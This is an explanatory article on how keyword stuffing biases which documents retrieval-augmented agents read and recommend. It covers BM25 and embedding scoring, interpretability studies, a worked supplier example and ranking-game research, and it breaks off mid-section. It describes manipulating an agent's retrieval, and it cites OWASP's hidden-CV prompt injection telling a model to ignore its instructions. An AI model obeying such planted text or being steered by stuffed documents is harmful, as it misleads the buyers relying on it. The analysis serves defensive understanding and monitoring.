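# Keyword stuffing in retrieval-augmented AI agents: how repeated words bias which documents an agent reads and recommends

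## How a retrieval agent decides what to read

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents for a question, and a language model answers from them as well as from what it learned in training. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching a document collection, comparing the results and recommending an option. Companies use these agents on contracts, product catalogues, supplier bids and other material that no public model was trained on. These collections are usually too large for the model to read in full, so a ranking step picks a few passages, and the model reads only those.

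Keyword stuffing means repeating the words of likely questions in a document to raise its rank without adding information. Web search companies have fought it for decades. With a retrieval agent, no person scrolls down the results to find documents that were ranked too low. The agent compares only the top-ranked documents, and its answer reads much the same whether or not something important is missing.

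### From documents to the top-k

Before anyone asks a question, the system's operator cuts each document into chunks, passages that the system indexes and retrieves as one unit. The simplest method is to cut the text into fixed lengths, with a slight overlap between neighbouring chunks. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review of the field, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this method fast and predictable but note that it splits content mid-thought. This can matter a good deal when an agent compares options. For example, a supplier's promised delivery time may be in one chunk and the condition that voids the promise in the next, and the system scores the two chunks separately.

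An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts on similar matters lie close together. When a question arrives, the system embeds it as well, and *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents* (2026) stresses that question and chunks have to share one vector space, since otherwise their positions would not be comparable. The usual closeness score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a question q and a chunk d it is

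cosine similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

where q · d multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the two vectors. With only two numbers per text, a question at (3, 4) and a chunk at (4, 3) score 24 / 25, or 0.96, while a chunk at (4, −3) scores 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Some systems skip the division: Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FlippedRAG*, define the relevance score as the plain product q · d, which gives the same order whenever all chunk embeddings have equal length. Neither version checks whether a chunk is true, or whether its author stands to gain from the answer.

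The system sorts the chunks by score and passes on the k highest-scoring ones (the top-k). This number is often small. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which compares chunking methods, uses a k of 5 in its main experiments. Its pipeline joins the five chunks and tells GPT-5 to answer from them. In such a system, the sixth-ranked chunk contributes nothing to the answer, even if it contains the decisive information.

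Many systems add a slower stage before selecting the final chunks, using a reranker, a model that reads the question and each chunk together and reorders the first results. Unlike an embedding model, which processes chunks before the question is known, a reranker can assess each chunk against the specific question. This takes a new computation for every question-chunk pair, so operators run it on a shortlist. The pipeline in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) fetches candidates from an Amazon knowledge base, removes duplicates, reorders the rest with a Cohere reranker and gives the language model the top five.

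The reranker may itself be a language model. *EffGen* (2026) presents a toolkit for building agents on small language models, which can rerank with a purpose-built model, a language model acting as a judge, or a set of simple rules. A model judge grades how relevant a passage is to a question. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) used a scale from 0 to 3. Any of these rerankers can improve the order of the shortlist, but none can bring back a chunk that the first search left out.

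### Keyword search, embedding search and hybrid search

Keyword search, which is older than embedding search, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question. The standard formula is called BM25. Tang and colleagues still consider it a strong baseline that needs little compute, and they cite a study in which an off-the-shelf BM25 retriever outperformed three popular embedding retrievers at fetching text for a language model. However, keyword search can miss paraphrases. If a buyer asks about "lead time" and a supplier has written "we ship within nine days", the two phrases share no words, so the supplier's answer adds nothing to its score.

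Embedding search can bridge that gap, but keyword search is better for part numbers and other exact strings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends storing both a keyword index for identifiers and numbers and an embedding index for synonyms and paraphrases. Hybrid search uses both and merges the results, commonly by reciprocal rank fusion. As *An End-to-End Ukrainian RAG for Local Deployment* (2026) explains, the system divides 1 by a chunk's rank in each list and adds the results. A chunk that ranks first in the keyword list and sixth in the embedding list gets 1 + 1/6, about 1.17. One that ranks eighth and second gets 1/8 + 1/2, about 0.63. (Many implementations add a constant to every rank first, which narrows the gap but doesn't change the order here.) A very high rank in one list can therefore make up for a middling rank in the other, so a document that does well only on word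 matches can still reach the shortlist.

In the pipelines described so far, a designer has fixed the order of steps. In an agent, according to Tang and colleagues, the model chooses at run time whether to retrieve, what to retrieve and how often. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic RAG, describes systems that give the model separate tools for keyword search, embedding search and reading specific document segments. This could help an agent that finds nothing on one supplier, because it can then search for that supplier by name. But being able to search again does not by itself make the agent robust, because every new search goes through a ranking, and an agent that keeps searching in the buyer's vocabulary gives a document full of that vocabulary several chances to appear.

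### Keyword stuffing before and after language models

*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) classifies the tricks people used to push web pages up the search results. It defines spamming as any deliberate action meant to win a page an "unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance", given the page's true value. Two of the tricks add words to a page, and the paper describes placing spam terms in the main text as "almost as old as search engines themselves". A spammer could add many unrelated terms, even whole dictionaries, so that the page turned up for all sorts of queries, or repeat a few chosen terms so that it scored very high for one query. The second trick is the form of keyword stuffing that matters for an agent with a predictable question.

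They also recorded that search engines by then gave low priority to the hidden keyword field in web pages, or ignored it altogether, because spammers had abused it so heavily. Search engines can't ignore a page's main text in the same way, because it is the content they need to search. To estimate the scale of spam, they had only three hand-checked samples from crawls of 2002 and 2003, in which 6.9% of pages, 8.1% of pages and 18% of sites were spam. From these they estimated that spam made up 10 to 15% of the web's content. The figures cover every kind of spam, including networks of fake links, and don't count repeated words separately.

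Google defines keyword stuffing as filling a page with keywords or numbers in an attempt to manipulate rankings, such as by repeating phrases so often that they sound unnatural. Its policy also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results. Google added that wording on 15 May 2026, extending existing rules without creating new ones, according to the search marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026). Google enforces the policy with automated detection and human reviewers, and it can demote or remove a page. A company that loads documents into its own index has no such protection unless it builds some.

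Tamber and Lin argue that stronger modern methods still need testing against classic manipulation. One of their techniques is keyword injection, in which they insert the question's content words, leaving out words like "the" and "of", into a chosen passage and measure how its rank changes.

### Prompt injection, false facts and honest optimisation

Prompt injection is text in a document that gives the language model instructions. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the security organisation OWASP, describes a typical case in which a job applicant hides white text on a white background in a CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and recommend this candidate. The trick works only if the model reads the text and obeys it. Keyword stuffing gives no instructions, and it takes effect earlier, when the system decides which chunks the model will read. A filter that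 looks for hidden commands would not flag a stuffed brochure.

Keyword stuffing differs from planting false facts, though attackers can combine the two. Tamber and Lin describe earlier attacks on RAG systems in which researchers wrote passages to make the model give wrong answers. When the researchers could not see inside the system, they put the question itself in front of the passage so that the search would find it. Stuffing alone doesn't require a false claim. Every sentence in a stuffed document can be true, in which case fact-checking the answer finds no error. The harm is that the stuffed document displaced other documents the agent would have read.

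Chen and colleagues studied a similar displacement for controversial questions. Normally, the system retrieves documents with diverse viewpoints and gives a balanced answer. They altered a few documents so that one opinion filled the top-k, and the model then summarised a one-sided set. They liken the method to black-hat search engine optimisation. However, their added text came from a model trained to imitate the target's retriever, which is a much more sophisticated method than repeating a phrase.

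Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or rewriting content so that AI search tools cite or recommend it. Much of it is unobjectionable. For example, a supplier that moves its delivery times from a footnote into a clear table, and labels them with the term buyers use, makes its document easier to retrieve and more useful. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina defined an action on a web page as spam if its purpose is to raise the page's ranking and it does nothing for the page's true value. This definition also works well for GEO. They accepted that some search optimisers benefit everyone by helping authors write well-structured pages, but thought most engaged in spamming.

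Question-like wording can also have a legitimate purpose. Tang and colleagues describe Doc2query, a method in which the system's operator generates likely questions for each document and appends them before indexing. The added questions bring the wording of documents, which state facts, closer to that of queries, which ask about them. When the operator does this for the whole collection, every supplier gets roughly the same help, but a supplier that adds very similar text only to its own bid gains an advantage over the others.

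A document can also be keyword-heavy by accident. A firm that makes a single product will name it in nearly every paragraph, and a page of frequently asked questions repeats buyers' questions. A larger competitor may describe an equally good product only once, under a house brand, in a brochure that covers forty others. Definitions of spam depend on intent, but a retriever computes its score from the text alone, so the honest specialist and the deliberate stuffer can get the same boost. Motive is therefore irrelevant to whether an agent's ranking is biased, but it matters for penalties, since a rule that penalizes repetition would also penalize the specialist.

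### Why supplier comparison is exposed

In procurement, the suppliers being compared write their own answers, brochures and company profiles. Each gains if the buyer's agent reads more of its text and less of its rivals'. The suppliers also have a good idea of which words to use, because the buyer sends them a questionnaire.

For their MIT master's project, *AI-powered RFx Intelligence for Strategic Supplier Excellence*, Paredes Delgado and Zaunick (2025) built a system of this kind for an American healthcare manufacturer that runs hundreds of bidding rounds a year. Their chatbot, Raffa, answers procurement staff's questions from past bids. It splits text into chunks of 1,200 characters with an overlap of 300, embeds them with an OpenAI model and retrieves them by similarity search. OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes the answer. It is instructed to use only the retrieved content and to say when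 that content doesn't contain the answer. One of the test prompts asked for common responses to "Describe your R&D capacity", a questionnaire item quoted in the exact wording that any bidder who had filled in the form would have known.

Raffa also rewrites the user's question before searching. If the first search returns fewer than two results with a similarity above 0.75, Raffa rewrites the question again in a simpler form focused on keywords. This is a sensible remedy for vague questions, but it may also favour keyword-heavy documents by reducing the question to the words they repeat. Paredes Delgado and Zaunick did not test for manipulation. For data privacy, they used thirty synthetic documents from fictional suppliers, none written to game the search.

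Both systems still missed information. When Paredes Delgado and Zaunick asked for the number of employees at each supplier, the first version of Raffa replied that it didn't know, although the figures were in its database. After they labelled the chunks with details such as supplier name and document type, and improved the prompts, it gave all three figures: 180, 300 and 95. The manufacturer's own AI platform, using the same synthetic documents, named only two of the three suppliers with experience in augmented reality. On real bids from more than forty suppliers, it failed to list them all, even though a single document contained the full list, and they concluded that it could not retrieve the full context. A buyer who sees a list of two suppliers has no reason to suspect a third, and the list would look the same if keyword stuffing had pushed the third out of the top-k.

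A recommendation is objective, in the narrow sense used here, if it depends on facts about the options and not on how often their documents repeat the question's words. One can test this by asking an agent to choose between two suppliers, rewriting one supplier's document to repeat the buyer's terms more often without changing the facts, and asking again. If the recommendation changes, it was not objective, even if every sentence in both answers is true.

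## Theory: why repeated words raise a relevance score

Keyword search and embedding search both tend to reward repetition, but for different reasons. The keyword-ranking formula BM25 counts words, so anyone with the formula can calculate how much each extra copy raises the score. An embedding model learns its response to repetition during training, not from an explicit word counter, so researchers have had to study simplified models and the internals of trained ones to explain it.

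### Keyword search: repeats count, but less each time

BM25 gives a document points for each word of the question and adds them up:

score = sum over the question's words of IDF × (k1 + 1) × tf / (k1 × B + tf)

where B = (1 − b) + b × dl / avdl

Term frequency (tf) is the number of times the word occurs in the document. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is a weight that is larger for rarer words, so "anodising" counts for more than "company". The document's length is dl, and the average length in the collection is avdl. The operator sets the constants k1, which controls how quickly repeats lose value, and b, which is between 0 and 1 and controls how much length matters. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive a version without the factor (k1 + 1), which doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every word. They report that k1 between 1.2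 and 2 and b between 0.5 and 0.8 work reasonably well in many circumstances.

For a document of average length, B is 1. With k1 = 1.2, the part of the formula that depends on tf is then 2.2 × tf / (1.2 + tf). One occurrence of a word gives 1.00, three give 1.57 and ten give 1.96. The second occurrence adds 0.375 and the tenth adds about 0.02, and the value stays below 2.2 however often the word appears. Robertson and Zaragoza call this saturation.

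The ceiling follows from a theory of how people write. In this theory, a document either is or isn't about the concept that a word denotes, and writers use the word more often when it is. Even a very high word count can only be evidence that the document is about the concept, so the amount it can add to the score is limited. The theory assumes that writers pick a topic and then write naturally. A supplier that adds words to improve its ranking breaks the link between count and topic, and the formula can't detect this.

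Saturation also applies to each word separately. Suppose a question contains three equally rare words. Six copies of one word are worth 1.83, but two copies of each are worth 3 × 1.375, or about 4.13. Repeating the whole question, which bidders know from the questionnaire, therefore raises the score much more than repeating one word.

The length penalty is a compromise between two explanations of why some documents are longer than others. If a long document uses more words to say the same thing, the formula should discount its word counts, but if it covers more material, the formula shouldn't. With b = 0.75, a single occurrence of a word in a document of twice the average length scores 0.71 instead of 1.00.

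The length penalty does little to stop stuffing, because stuffing adds little length. Suppose a 200-word document, average for its collection, mentions a word from the question once. Nine more copies bring it to 209 words and raise the term-frequency factor from 1.00 to 1.957, compared with 1.964 if there were no length penalty. The penalty affects a long, thorough document much more. At ten times the average length, a single mention gives a factor of only 0.21. Lv and Zhai (2011), in *Lower-Bounding Term Frequency Normalization*, argue that retrieval formulas of this kind penalise very long documents too heavily.

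Scoring formulas reward repetition by design. *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics* (Fang, Tao and Zhai, 2004) proposes six axioms that any reasonable scoring formula should satisfy. The term-frequency axiom says that if two documents are equally long, the one with more occurrences of a word from the question should score higher. A companion axiom requires the gain from each extra occurrence to shrink, as it does in BM25. A third requires a document to score higher after someone lengthens it by adding more copies of a question word, which is essentially keyword stuffing. This rule is sensible for text written in good faith, since a document that keeps mentioning lead times probably has more to say about them.

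Fang and colleagues also found that in the original BM25 formula, extra copies of a word lower the score if the word occurs in more than half of the documents, because its IDF is then negative. For a word found in 60 of 100 documents, the IDF is −0.40. This could make stuffing less effective in a folder of bids that all answer the same questionnaire, because most of them will contain the questionnaire's words. But Fang and colleagues treated the negative values as a flaw and proposed a replacement that stays positive, at 0.52 for the same word. The replacement improves the formula for ordinary searches, but it also makes repeating common words raise the score again.

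### Embedding search: the share of the text counts

*Agentic Large Language Models* traces cosine similarity to the vector space model that Salton and colleagues formalised in 1975, which represents a document as a list of word weights, one for each word in the vocabulary. Repeating a word turns the document's vector towards that word, and so towards any question that contains it. Modern embedding models learn their vectors from data, but systems still compare them using cosine similarity.

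A toy model shows what this can do to a chunk. Suppose that a chunk's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings, all of length 1. A share p of the sentences points exactly along the question, and the rest point in one direction at right angles to it. The average then extends p along the question and 1 − p across it, and its length is √(p² + (1 − p)²) by Pythagoras. The cosine of the angle is the first of these divided by the length:

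cosine similarity = p / √(p² + (1 − p)²)

For a chunk of ten sentences, this gives a score of 0.24 when two of them resemble the question (p = 0.2), 0.71 when five do (p = 0.5) and 0.97 when eight do (p = 0.8). The model does not distinguish sentences that answer the question from sentences that echo it. The vectors for "Our lead time is nine days" and "We know how much lead time matters to you" could both point roughly towards the vector for "What is your lead time?"

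The toy model's score does not saturate early, as BM25's does. Going from two copies of a word to eight raises BM25's term-frequency factor by 39%, whereas going from two question-like sentences in ten to eight in ten quadruples the toy model's score. The curve gets steeper at first. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.13 to the score, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.16. The curve must eventually flatten because a cosine can't exceed 1, but by then most of the chunk is question-like text.

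In the toy model, a chunk's length does not affect its score. A chunk with two sentences out of ten on the question's topic scores 0.24, and so does one with twenty out of a hundred. Adding other topics lowers the score. If a supplier adds a paragraph on warranty terms to its chunk on delivery times, the chunk becomes more informative but matches a question about delivery less closely. A chunk that only repeats the same point keeps its score however long it gets.

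In *From Association to Causation*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a case that fits this pattern. The query, run on a company's collection of 471 documents, asked how to assess the security of cross-border data transfers. An ordinary retriever ranked a text about an automotive data guideline in the top five and the national guideline on this kind of assessment sixth, so an agent that read only the top five would have missed the national guideline. According to Liu and colleagues, the automotive text contained more occurrences of "data", "cross-border", "security" and "assessment". The national guideline used these words mainly in its section titles and described the procedure in other vocabulary. They didn't test whether removing the repeated words would have changed the order, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. They also don't suggest that anyone wrote the automotive text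 to manipulate the search.

### Where real embedding models differ from the toy

Many real models don't average sentences. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) uses BGE-M3, an open embedding model that represents the whole text with the vector of a single summary token placed at its start. Other models average word vectors, but only after many layers of processing have mixed each word with its neighbours. In either case, the tenth copy of a phrase may contribute less than the first. Averaging is still a reasonable starting point, and Liu and colleagues call the weighted mean the standard way to combine word vectors.

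The toy model also assumes that all the other sentences point in the same direction. Real sentences on other topics differ from one another, so their average is shorter and the question-like sentences have more effect on the score. If the eight other sentences in a ten-sentence chunk were all at right angles to one another, two question-like sentences would give a score of 0.58 instead of 0.24.

Unrelated text also doesn't have to be at right angles to the question. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) examines how far a model's embeddings are concentrated in one part of the space. When they are concentrated, even an irrelevant chunk can have a fairly high cosine with the question, so scores fall in a narrower band than the toy example's 0 to 1. Stuffing then raises a chunk's score by less, but the chunk also needs a smaller increase to outrank its competitors because their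 scores are closer together.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also show that the best single direction for a chunk meant to rank well for many questions is the average of the questions' embeddings. This is because the sum of the chunk's dot products (q · d) with the questions equals its dot product with the sum of their embeddings. An author who expects twenty questions about delivery doesn't have to know how each buyer will phrase them, because wording close to their common theme should bring the chunk nearer to all of them.

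In one study, models built for the dot product were more vulnerable to manipulation than models built for cosine similarity. One likely reason is that the dot product also increases with the length of the chunk's vector, which cosine similarity divides out. But an optimisation program with access to the model wrote the study's passages, so we can't tell from the results how much a person gains by repeating ordinary words.

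None of these differences supplies a saturation term or a length penalty like those engineers built into BM25, which an operator can see and adjust. If an embedding model has anything similar, it learned it in training, and finding out requires inspecting or testing the model.

### What researchers found inside trained models

In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) looked for the term-frequency axiom inside TAS-B, a small embedding model. TAS-B has six layers with twelve attention heads each. An attention head computes how much information each word takes from every other word in the text.

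Researchers took questions and passages from MS MARCO, a public collection for testing search, and made two versions of each passage. One version ended with an extra word from the question, such as a second "snowfall" in a passage about average snowfall in New York. The other ended with the filler word "a", to keep the lengths equal. They then ran the model on the filler version but replaced one component's output with what it had produced for the version with the extra question word. If this raised the score to that version's level, the component carried the information about the extra word.

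Four of the 72 heads stood out. Two in the early layers linked the added word to other copies of the same word, in effect detecting duplicates. Two in later layers did not, and Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff suggest that these combine the early heads' output into a broader signal of relevance. In the last two layers, the information moved into the summary token, from which TAS-B computes its score. Disabling the four heads reduced performance significantly.

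The four heads strongly affected the most relevant tenth of passages for each question and had almost no effect on the least relevant tenth, even though those passages also contained a question word. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff infer that the heads amplify existing relevance. If so, repetition most helps documents that are already on topic, as every bid in a supplier comparison is. However, they tested only one model and selected the 100 questions, out of about 6,800, for which the added words changed the scores most. Their work therefore locates the signal without measuring how strong it is for a typical question.

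Two teams at the University of Amsterdam have since repeated the study. In *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025) found the same four heads in English. In Spanish and Chinese, information about the added word again collected in its copies and in the summary token, but no individual heads stood out. The team suggests this is because the model learned from English text.

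They also examined the axiom that extra irrelevant words should not raise a document's score. They report that BM25 almost always satisfies it, while TAS-B often violates it. Adding one irrelevant word to a passage didn't consistently lower its score, so they doubled the passage's length with copies of an irrelevant word to get a clear drop. Information about length does reach TAS-B's summary token, but the model has nothing as dependable as BM25's length penalty.

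*Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (van Marken and Petcu, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on saturation. Van Marken and Petcu corrected an error in the original code, which had put the filler word in the wrong place, and this reduced the four heads to three. They then added more and more copies of the same question word. The score fell in about 8% of cases when they went from one added copy to two, and in 39% when they went from ten to eleven. In preliminary runs with up to fifty copies, the gains beyond ten were below 0.5%. After about five copies, the score depended mainly on the other question words in the passage.

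TAS-B therefore seems to have learned a kind of saturation that nobody designed. It is stronger than BM25's, since an extra copy of a word can lower the score. This is evidence against the crudest stuffing, a single word repeated in a row, but much weaker evidence against a brochure that works the whole question into ordinary sentences. Van Marken and Petcu warn that their passages were unnatural and probably unlike anything in the model's training data. They also found that the model came to favour passages with a greater variety of question words, which a well-written stuffed document would have.

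*Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) similarly examines a reranker, a twelve-layer model based on MiniLM. Thirteen of its attention heads match words in the question with words in the document. In most of them, attention rises sharply at a word's first occurrence and only slightly with each further one. These heads also respond to document length. The model stores each word's rarity in its table of initial word vectors. When Lu and colleagues edited a word's stored rarity, the scores of documents that repeated the word mostly changed in the expected direction.

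They then combined these parts into a simple linear formula. Its output had a correlation of 0.82 with the reranker's actual scores, compared with 0.42 for ordinary BM25. Across twelve other datasets, the median correlation was 0.84. The formula explains much of the reranker's behaviour, but not all of it. The reranker also treated exact matches and close synonyms almost identically. In principle, an author could therefore gain by piling up synonyms of the buyer's terms, which a filter that counts exact repeats would not detect.

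These studies suggest that neural models still rely partly on word matching. The embedding model and the reranker are quite different, but both contain components that respond to repeated question words, and both have learned to discount repeats to some extent. An embedding model can share part of BM25's weakness to repeated words without containing a copy of BM25.

### How chunking multiplies the effect

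All of these scores rate one text at a time. Robertson and Zaragoza explicitly assume that one can assess a document's relevance to a need without reference to other documents, though they concede that this is arguable. The assumption fits poorly when an agent compares options. A fifth chunk about one supplier is usually worth less to the agent than a first chunk about another, but a standard ranking doesn't discount the fifth chunk.

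Chunking gives an author two ways to exploit this. The first is to concentrate the sentences that resemble the question in one chunk. In the toy model, a forty-sentence document with eight such sentences has p = 0.2 and scores 0.24 as a whole. If all eight fall into one ten-sentence chunk, that chunk has p = 0.8 and scores 0.97.

The other way is to spread question-like wording through a longer document. If every chunk of a stuffed brochure has p = 0.6, each scores 0.83 in the toy model. Five of these chunks would take all five places when k = 5, excluding a competitor whose only relevant chunk scores 0.71. This would happen even if nothing in the brochure were more informative than the competitor's chunk.

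Chunking also weakens both of BM25's safeguards. Saturation starts again in every chunk. Ten copies of a word in a single text score 1.96, but the same ten copies spread evenly over five chunks of average length produce five separate entries that score 1.38 each. The length penalty has almost no effect, because fixed-length chunks are all close to the average length. Overlap between neighbouring chunks slightly increases the effect of repetition, because a keyword-heavy sentence in the shared text counts in both.

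Some systems rank whole documents by combining their chunk scores, so the ranking depends on how the scores are combined. *How Can AI Find My Model?* (2026) adds up a document's chunk scores with shrinking weights. The best chunk's score counts in full, the second-best is multiplied by 0.7, the third by 0.49, and so on. A document with one excellent chunk at 0.95 and four at 0.30 gets 1.48, which ranks it below a document with five chunks at 0.80, which gets 2.22.

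*Doc2Query++* (2025) follows the opposite rule in a related setting, where the operator adds likely questions to every document. Only the added question that best matches the user's counts towards a document's score. Applied to chunks, this rule would reverse the result, 0.95 to 0.80. It removes the advantage of many similar chunks, but a single chunk packed with the buyer's wording can still win. Ranking documents this way also doesn't help if the system then fills the top-k with chunks from the winning document alone.

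### How large is the effect?

Theory almost completely predicts how repeated words affect BM25 rankings, since one can use the formula, its constants and the collection to calculate how far a stuffed chunk will rise. For embeddings, theory can at most suggest whether repetition is likely to raise or lower the score, and van Marken and Petcu's results show that repeating one word too often can reverse even the direction of the effect.

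Stuffing gets a chunk in front of an agent only if it raises the chunk's score by more than the gap to the competing chunks. If the sixth-ranked chunk trails the fifth by 0.01, a gain of 0.02 moves it into a top-k of five, but if the gap is 0.20, the same gain is not enough. No formula gives the gain or the gap for a trained embedding model, and both vary with the model, the wording and the collection.

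The studies of attention heads don't supply them either. They examined two small models and tested added words on questions chosen because such words had a large effect. A larger, newer embedding model might give repetition less weight, or it might detect question-like wording so well that a few repeats are enough to raise a passage's score. To find out, researchers have to add words to real passages and measure how the rankings change.

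## A supplier comparison worked through with numbers

Suppose a buyer asks an agent which of three suppliers delivers bearings most reliably. Supplier A delivers 97% of its orders on time, B 94% and C 88%, so the right answer is A. Each supplier's document is split into four chunks, and the agent reads the five of the twelve chunks with the highest similarity scores. Each supplier's on-time rate appears in only one chunk (A2, B2 or C1). The table shows three versions of the bids, with the top five scores of each version in bold. All the figures, including the similarity scores, are invented.

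| Chunk | Original bids | C stuffs | All three stuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **.71** | **.71** | **.83** |
| A2 (on-time rate) | **.64** | .64 | .64 |
| A3 | .52 | .52 | **.79** |
| A4 | .41 | .41 | .74 |
| B1 | **.69** | .69 | **.81** |
| B2 (on-time rate) | **.60** | .60 | .60 |
| B3 | .50 | .50 | .77 |
| B4 | .40 | .40 | .73 |
| C1 (on-time rate) | **.66** | **.82** | **.82** |
| C2 | .58 | **.80** | **.80** |
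| C3 | .49 | **.78** | .78 |
| C4 | .38 | **.75** | .75 |

With the original bids, the agent reads A1, B1, C1, A2 and B2. It has all three on-time rates and recommends A. Three measures describe what the agent had to work with:

- Coverage is the share of the compared options with at least one chunk in the top-k. Here it is 3/3.
- Context share is the share of the top-k chunks that come from one option's documents. C's context share is 1/5, or 20%.
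- Decisive-fact recall is the share of the facts needed for a correct choice that appear in the top-k. The buyer needs three on-time rates and the agent has all of them, so this is also 3/3.

### One stuffed bid

Now C repeats the buyer's terms throughout its document without changing any facts. Its chunks take the top four places, and A1 comes fifth. Coverage falls to 2/3, C's context share rises to 80% and decisive-fact recall falls to 1/3. The agent has C's rate, a chunk about A that doesn't give A's rate, and nothing about B.

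A careful agent might report that figures are missing, or search again for them. But if it is told to name one supplier, it may well choose C, the only one whose delivery rate it has read. C delivers 12 orders in 100 late and A delivers 3, so the buyer would get four times as many late deliveries as from A, even though no document contained a false statement.

Smaller gains could also have pushed out useful passages. If only C2 had risen, from .58 to .61, it would have pushed out B2. The agent would have lost B's rate but still had enough information to prefer A to C. If C2 and C3 had both reached .65, they would have pushed out A's rate too. Coverage would still have been 3/3, because A1 and B1 would have stayed in the top five, but decisive-fact recall would have fallen to 1/3. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same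 sensitivity to the top-k cutoff in AI search tools and points out that users can't see what the cutoff excluded.

### When all three suppliers stuff

Suppose A and B respond by adding the buyer's terms to every chunk except the one with their on-time rate, perhaps because the rate is in a table of service statistics that their marketing staff don't edit. The agent now reads A1, C1, B1, C2 and A3. Coverage is back to 3/3, and C's context share is down to 40%, the same as A's. But decisive-fact recall is still 1/3, because C's on-time rate is the only one the agent has.

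When every supplier stuffs, the effects on their visibility largely cancel out, but the buyer is worse off than when only C stuffed. In that case A2 and B2 ranked seventh and eighth, so raising k from 5 to 8 would have recovered both rates. Now they rank eleventh and twelfth out of twelve chunks, so even an agent with k = 10 would miss both. Retrieving separately for each supplier would not recover the rates either, unless the system took all four of a supplier's chunks, because A2 and B2 now have the lowest scores in their own documents.

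An operator monitoring the agent can compute coverage and context share automatically if each chunk carries its supplier's name. Decisive-fact recall takes more work, because someone has to decide beforehand which facts matter and find them in the documents. When all three suppliers stuff keywords, coverage and context share look normal, and only decisive-fact recall reveals the problem.

This invented example shows that true documents can still produce a misleading comparison, and that equal effort by all suppliers doesn't necessarily fix it. It doesn't show how common this outcome is or how much repetition raises real scores. The table assumes that C gains between .16 and .37 per chunk, and a real embedding model might give it much less. The example also assumes that the agent doesn't search again and that it prefers a supplier with a mediocre rate to one with no rate. The experiments that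 measured shifts in recommendations are a better guide to how agents behave.

### Authors who compete for rank

Since well before AI agents, researchers have studied this kind of contest, in which authors keep rewriting their documents to outrank one another. Much of the work starts from the probability ranking principle, which Robertson formulated in 1977. Under this principle, a search engine ranks documents by how likely they are to be relevant. For a fixed collection, this ranking serves users best if they all value the same things and one document's relevance doesn't depend on the others.

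*A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) examines what happens when publishers respond to rankings. In one example, a web page has some sections that no other page has. If the page ranks low for popular queries, its publisher may remove those sections to put more emphasis on the popular topics, and readers lose the unique information.

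In the simplest model, two publishers each write about one topic. Two thirds of queries concern topic 1 and one third concern topic 2. Only the top-ranked document earns anything, and ties are broken at random. If both publishers write about topic 1, each ranks first for a third of all queries. A publisher that switched to topic 2 would also rank first for a third, so neither gains by switching, and the third of queries about topic 2 get no relevant answer. If the publishers covered different topics, every query would get a relevant answer. The price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the best possible outcome to the worst stable one, is therefore 1 / (2/3) = 1.5.

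Ben Basat and colleagues prove that no ranking rule can do better with these queries if each document covers one topic, but a different rule can help if a document may cover both. The probability ranking principle puts a document wholly about topic 1 above a mixed one, so publishers have little reason to write mixed documents. A rule that sometimes ranks the mixed document first, at random, encourages them to write one. This rule brings the price of anarchy close to 1 if readers get almost as much from a mixed document as from a specialised one. Embedding search can similarly discourage suppliers from covering a second topic in a chunk.

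The model assumes that a publisher profits only to the extent that the reader benefits, but in the supplier comparison, C profits from the buyer's mistake. The model also counts only the top-ranked document, while the agent reads five chunks. In both cases, though, the best ranking rule for fixed documents may not be the best one when authors respond to it.

The principle does have an advantage in stability, at least in some models. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018) proves that under the principle, publishers who keep making changes that improve their own position eventually reach a state in which none of them can gain by changing alone. Under other ranking methods, they may never settle. But *The Search for Stability* (2023), which uses a different model, gives a case with two publishers who start from the same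 document, in which the principle allows no such stable state where each publisher sticks to one document.

*The Ranking Game* (Ben Basat and Kravi, 2016) simulates keyword stuffing and includes a small example in which first place is worth 1 and adding a word subtracts 0.75. The lower-ranked page adds a query word it lacks and takes the lead. The other page does the same and regains it. The page that moved first would lose more by continuing than the lead is worth, so the contest stops. The pages end in their original order, but each now contains an extra word added only to improve its ranking.

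The full simulation used 79 queries with 20 news articles each, ranked by BM25. In each turn, an article could add up to three words from the query, with a small penalty per word. The share of relevant articles in the top five fell from 48.4% to 44.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second version chose at random among articles with nearly equal scores, so a slightly higher score no longer guaranteed a better rank. Keyword stuffing decreased when a wide range of scores counted as nearly equal. It increased when the range was very narrow, possibly because adding words could lift a leading article out of the random draw.

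#### Competitions between people

Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, ran a competition with 52 students, who earned extra exam credit when their texts ranked high for queries such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Five or six students competed on each of the 31 queries. Over eight rounds, they wrote and revised texts of up to 150 words. They saw the previous round's ranking but didn't know how the system had produced it.

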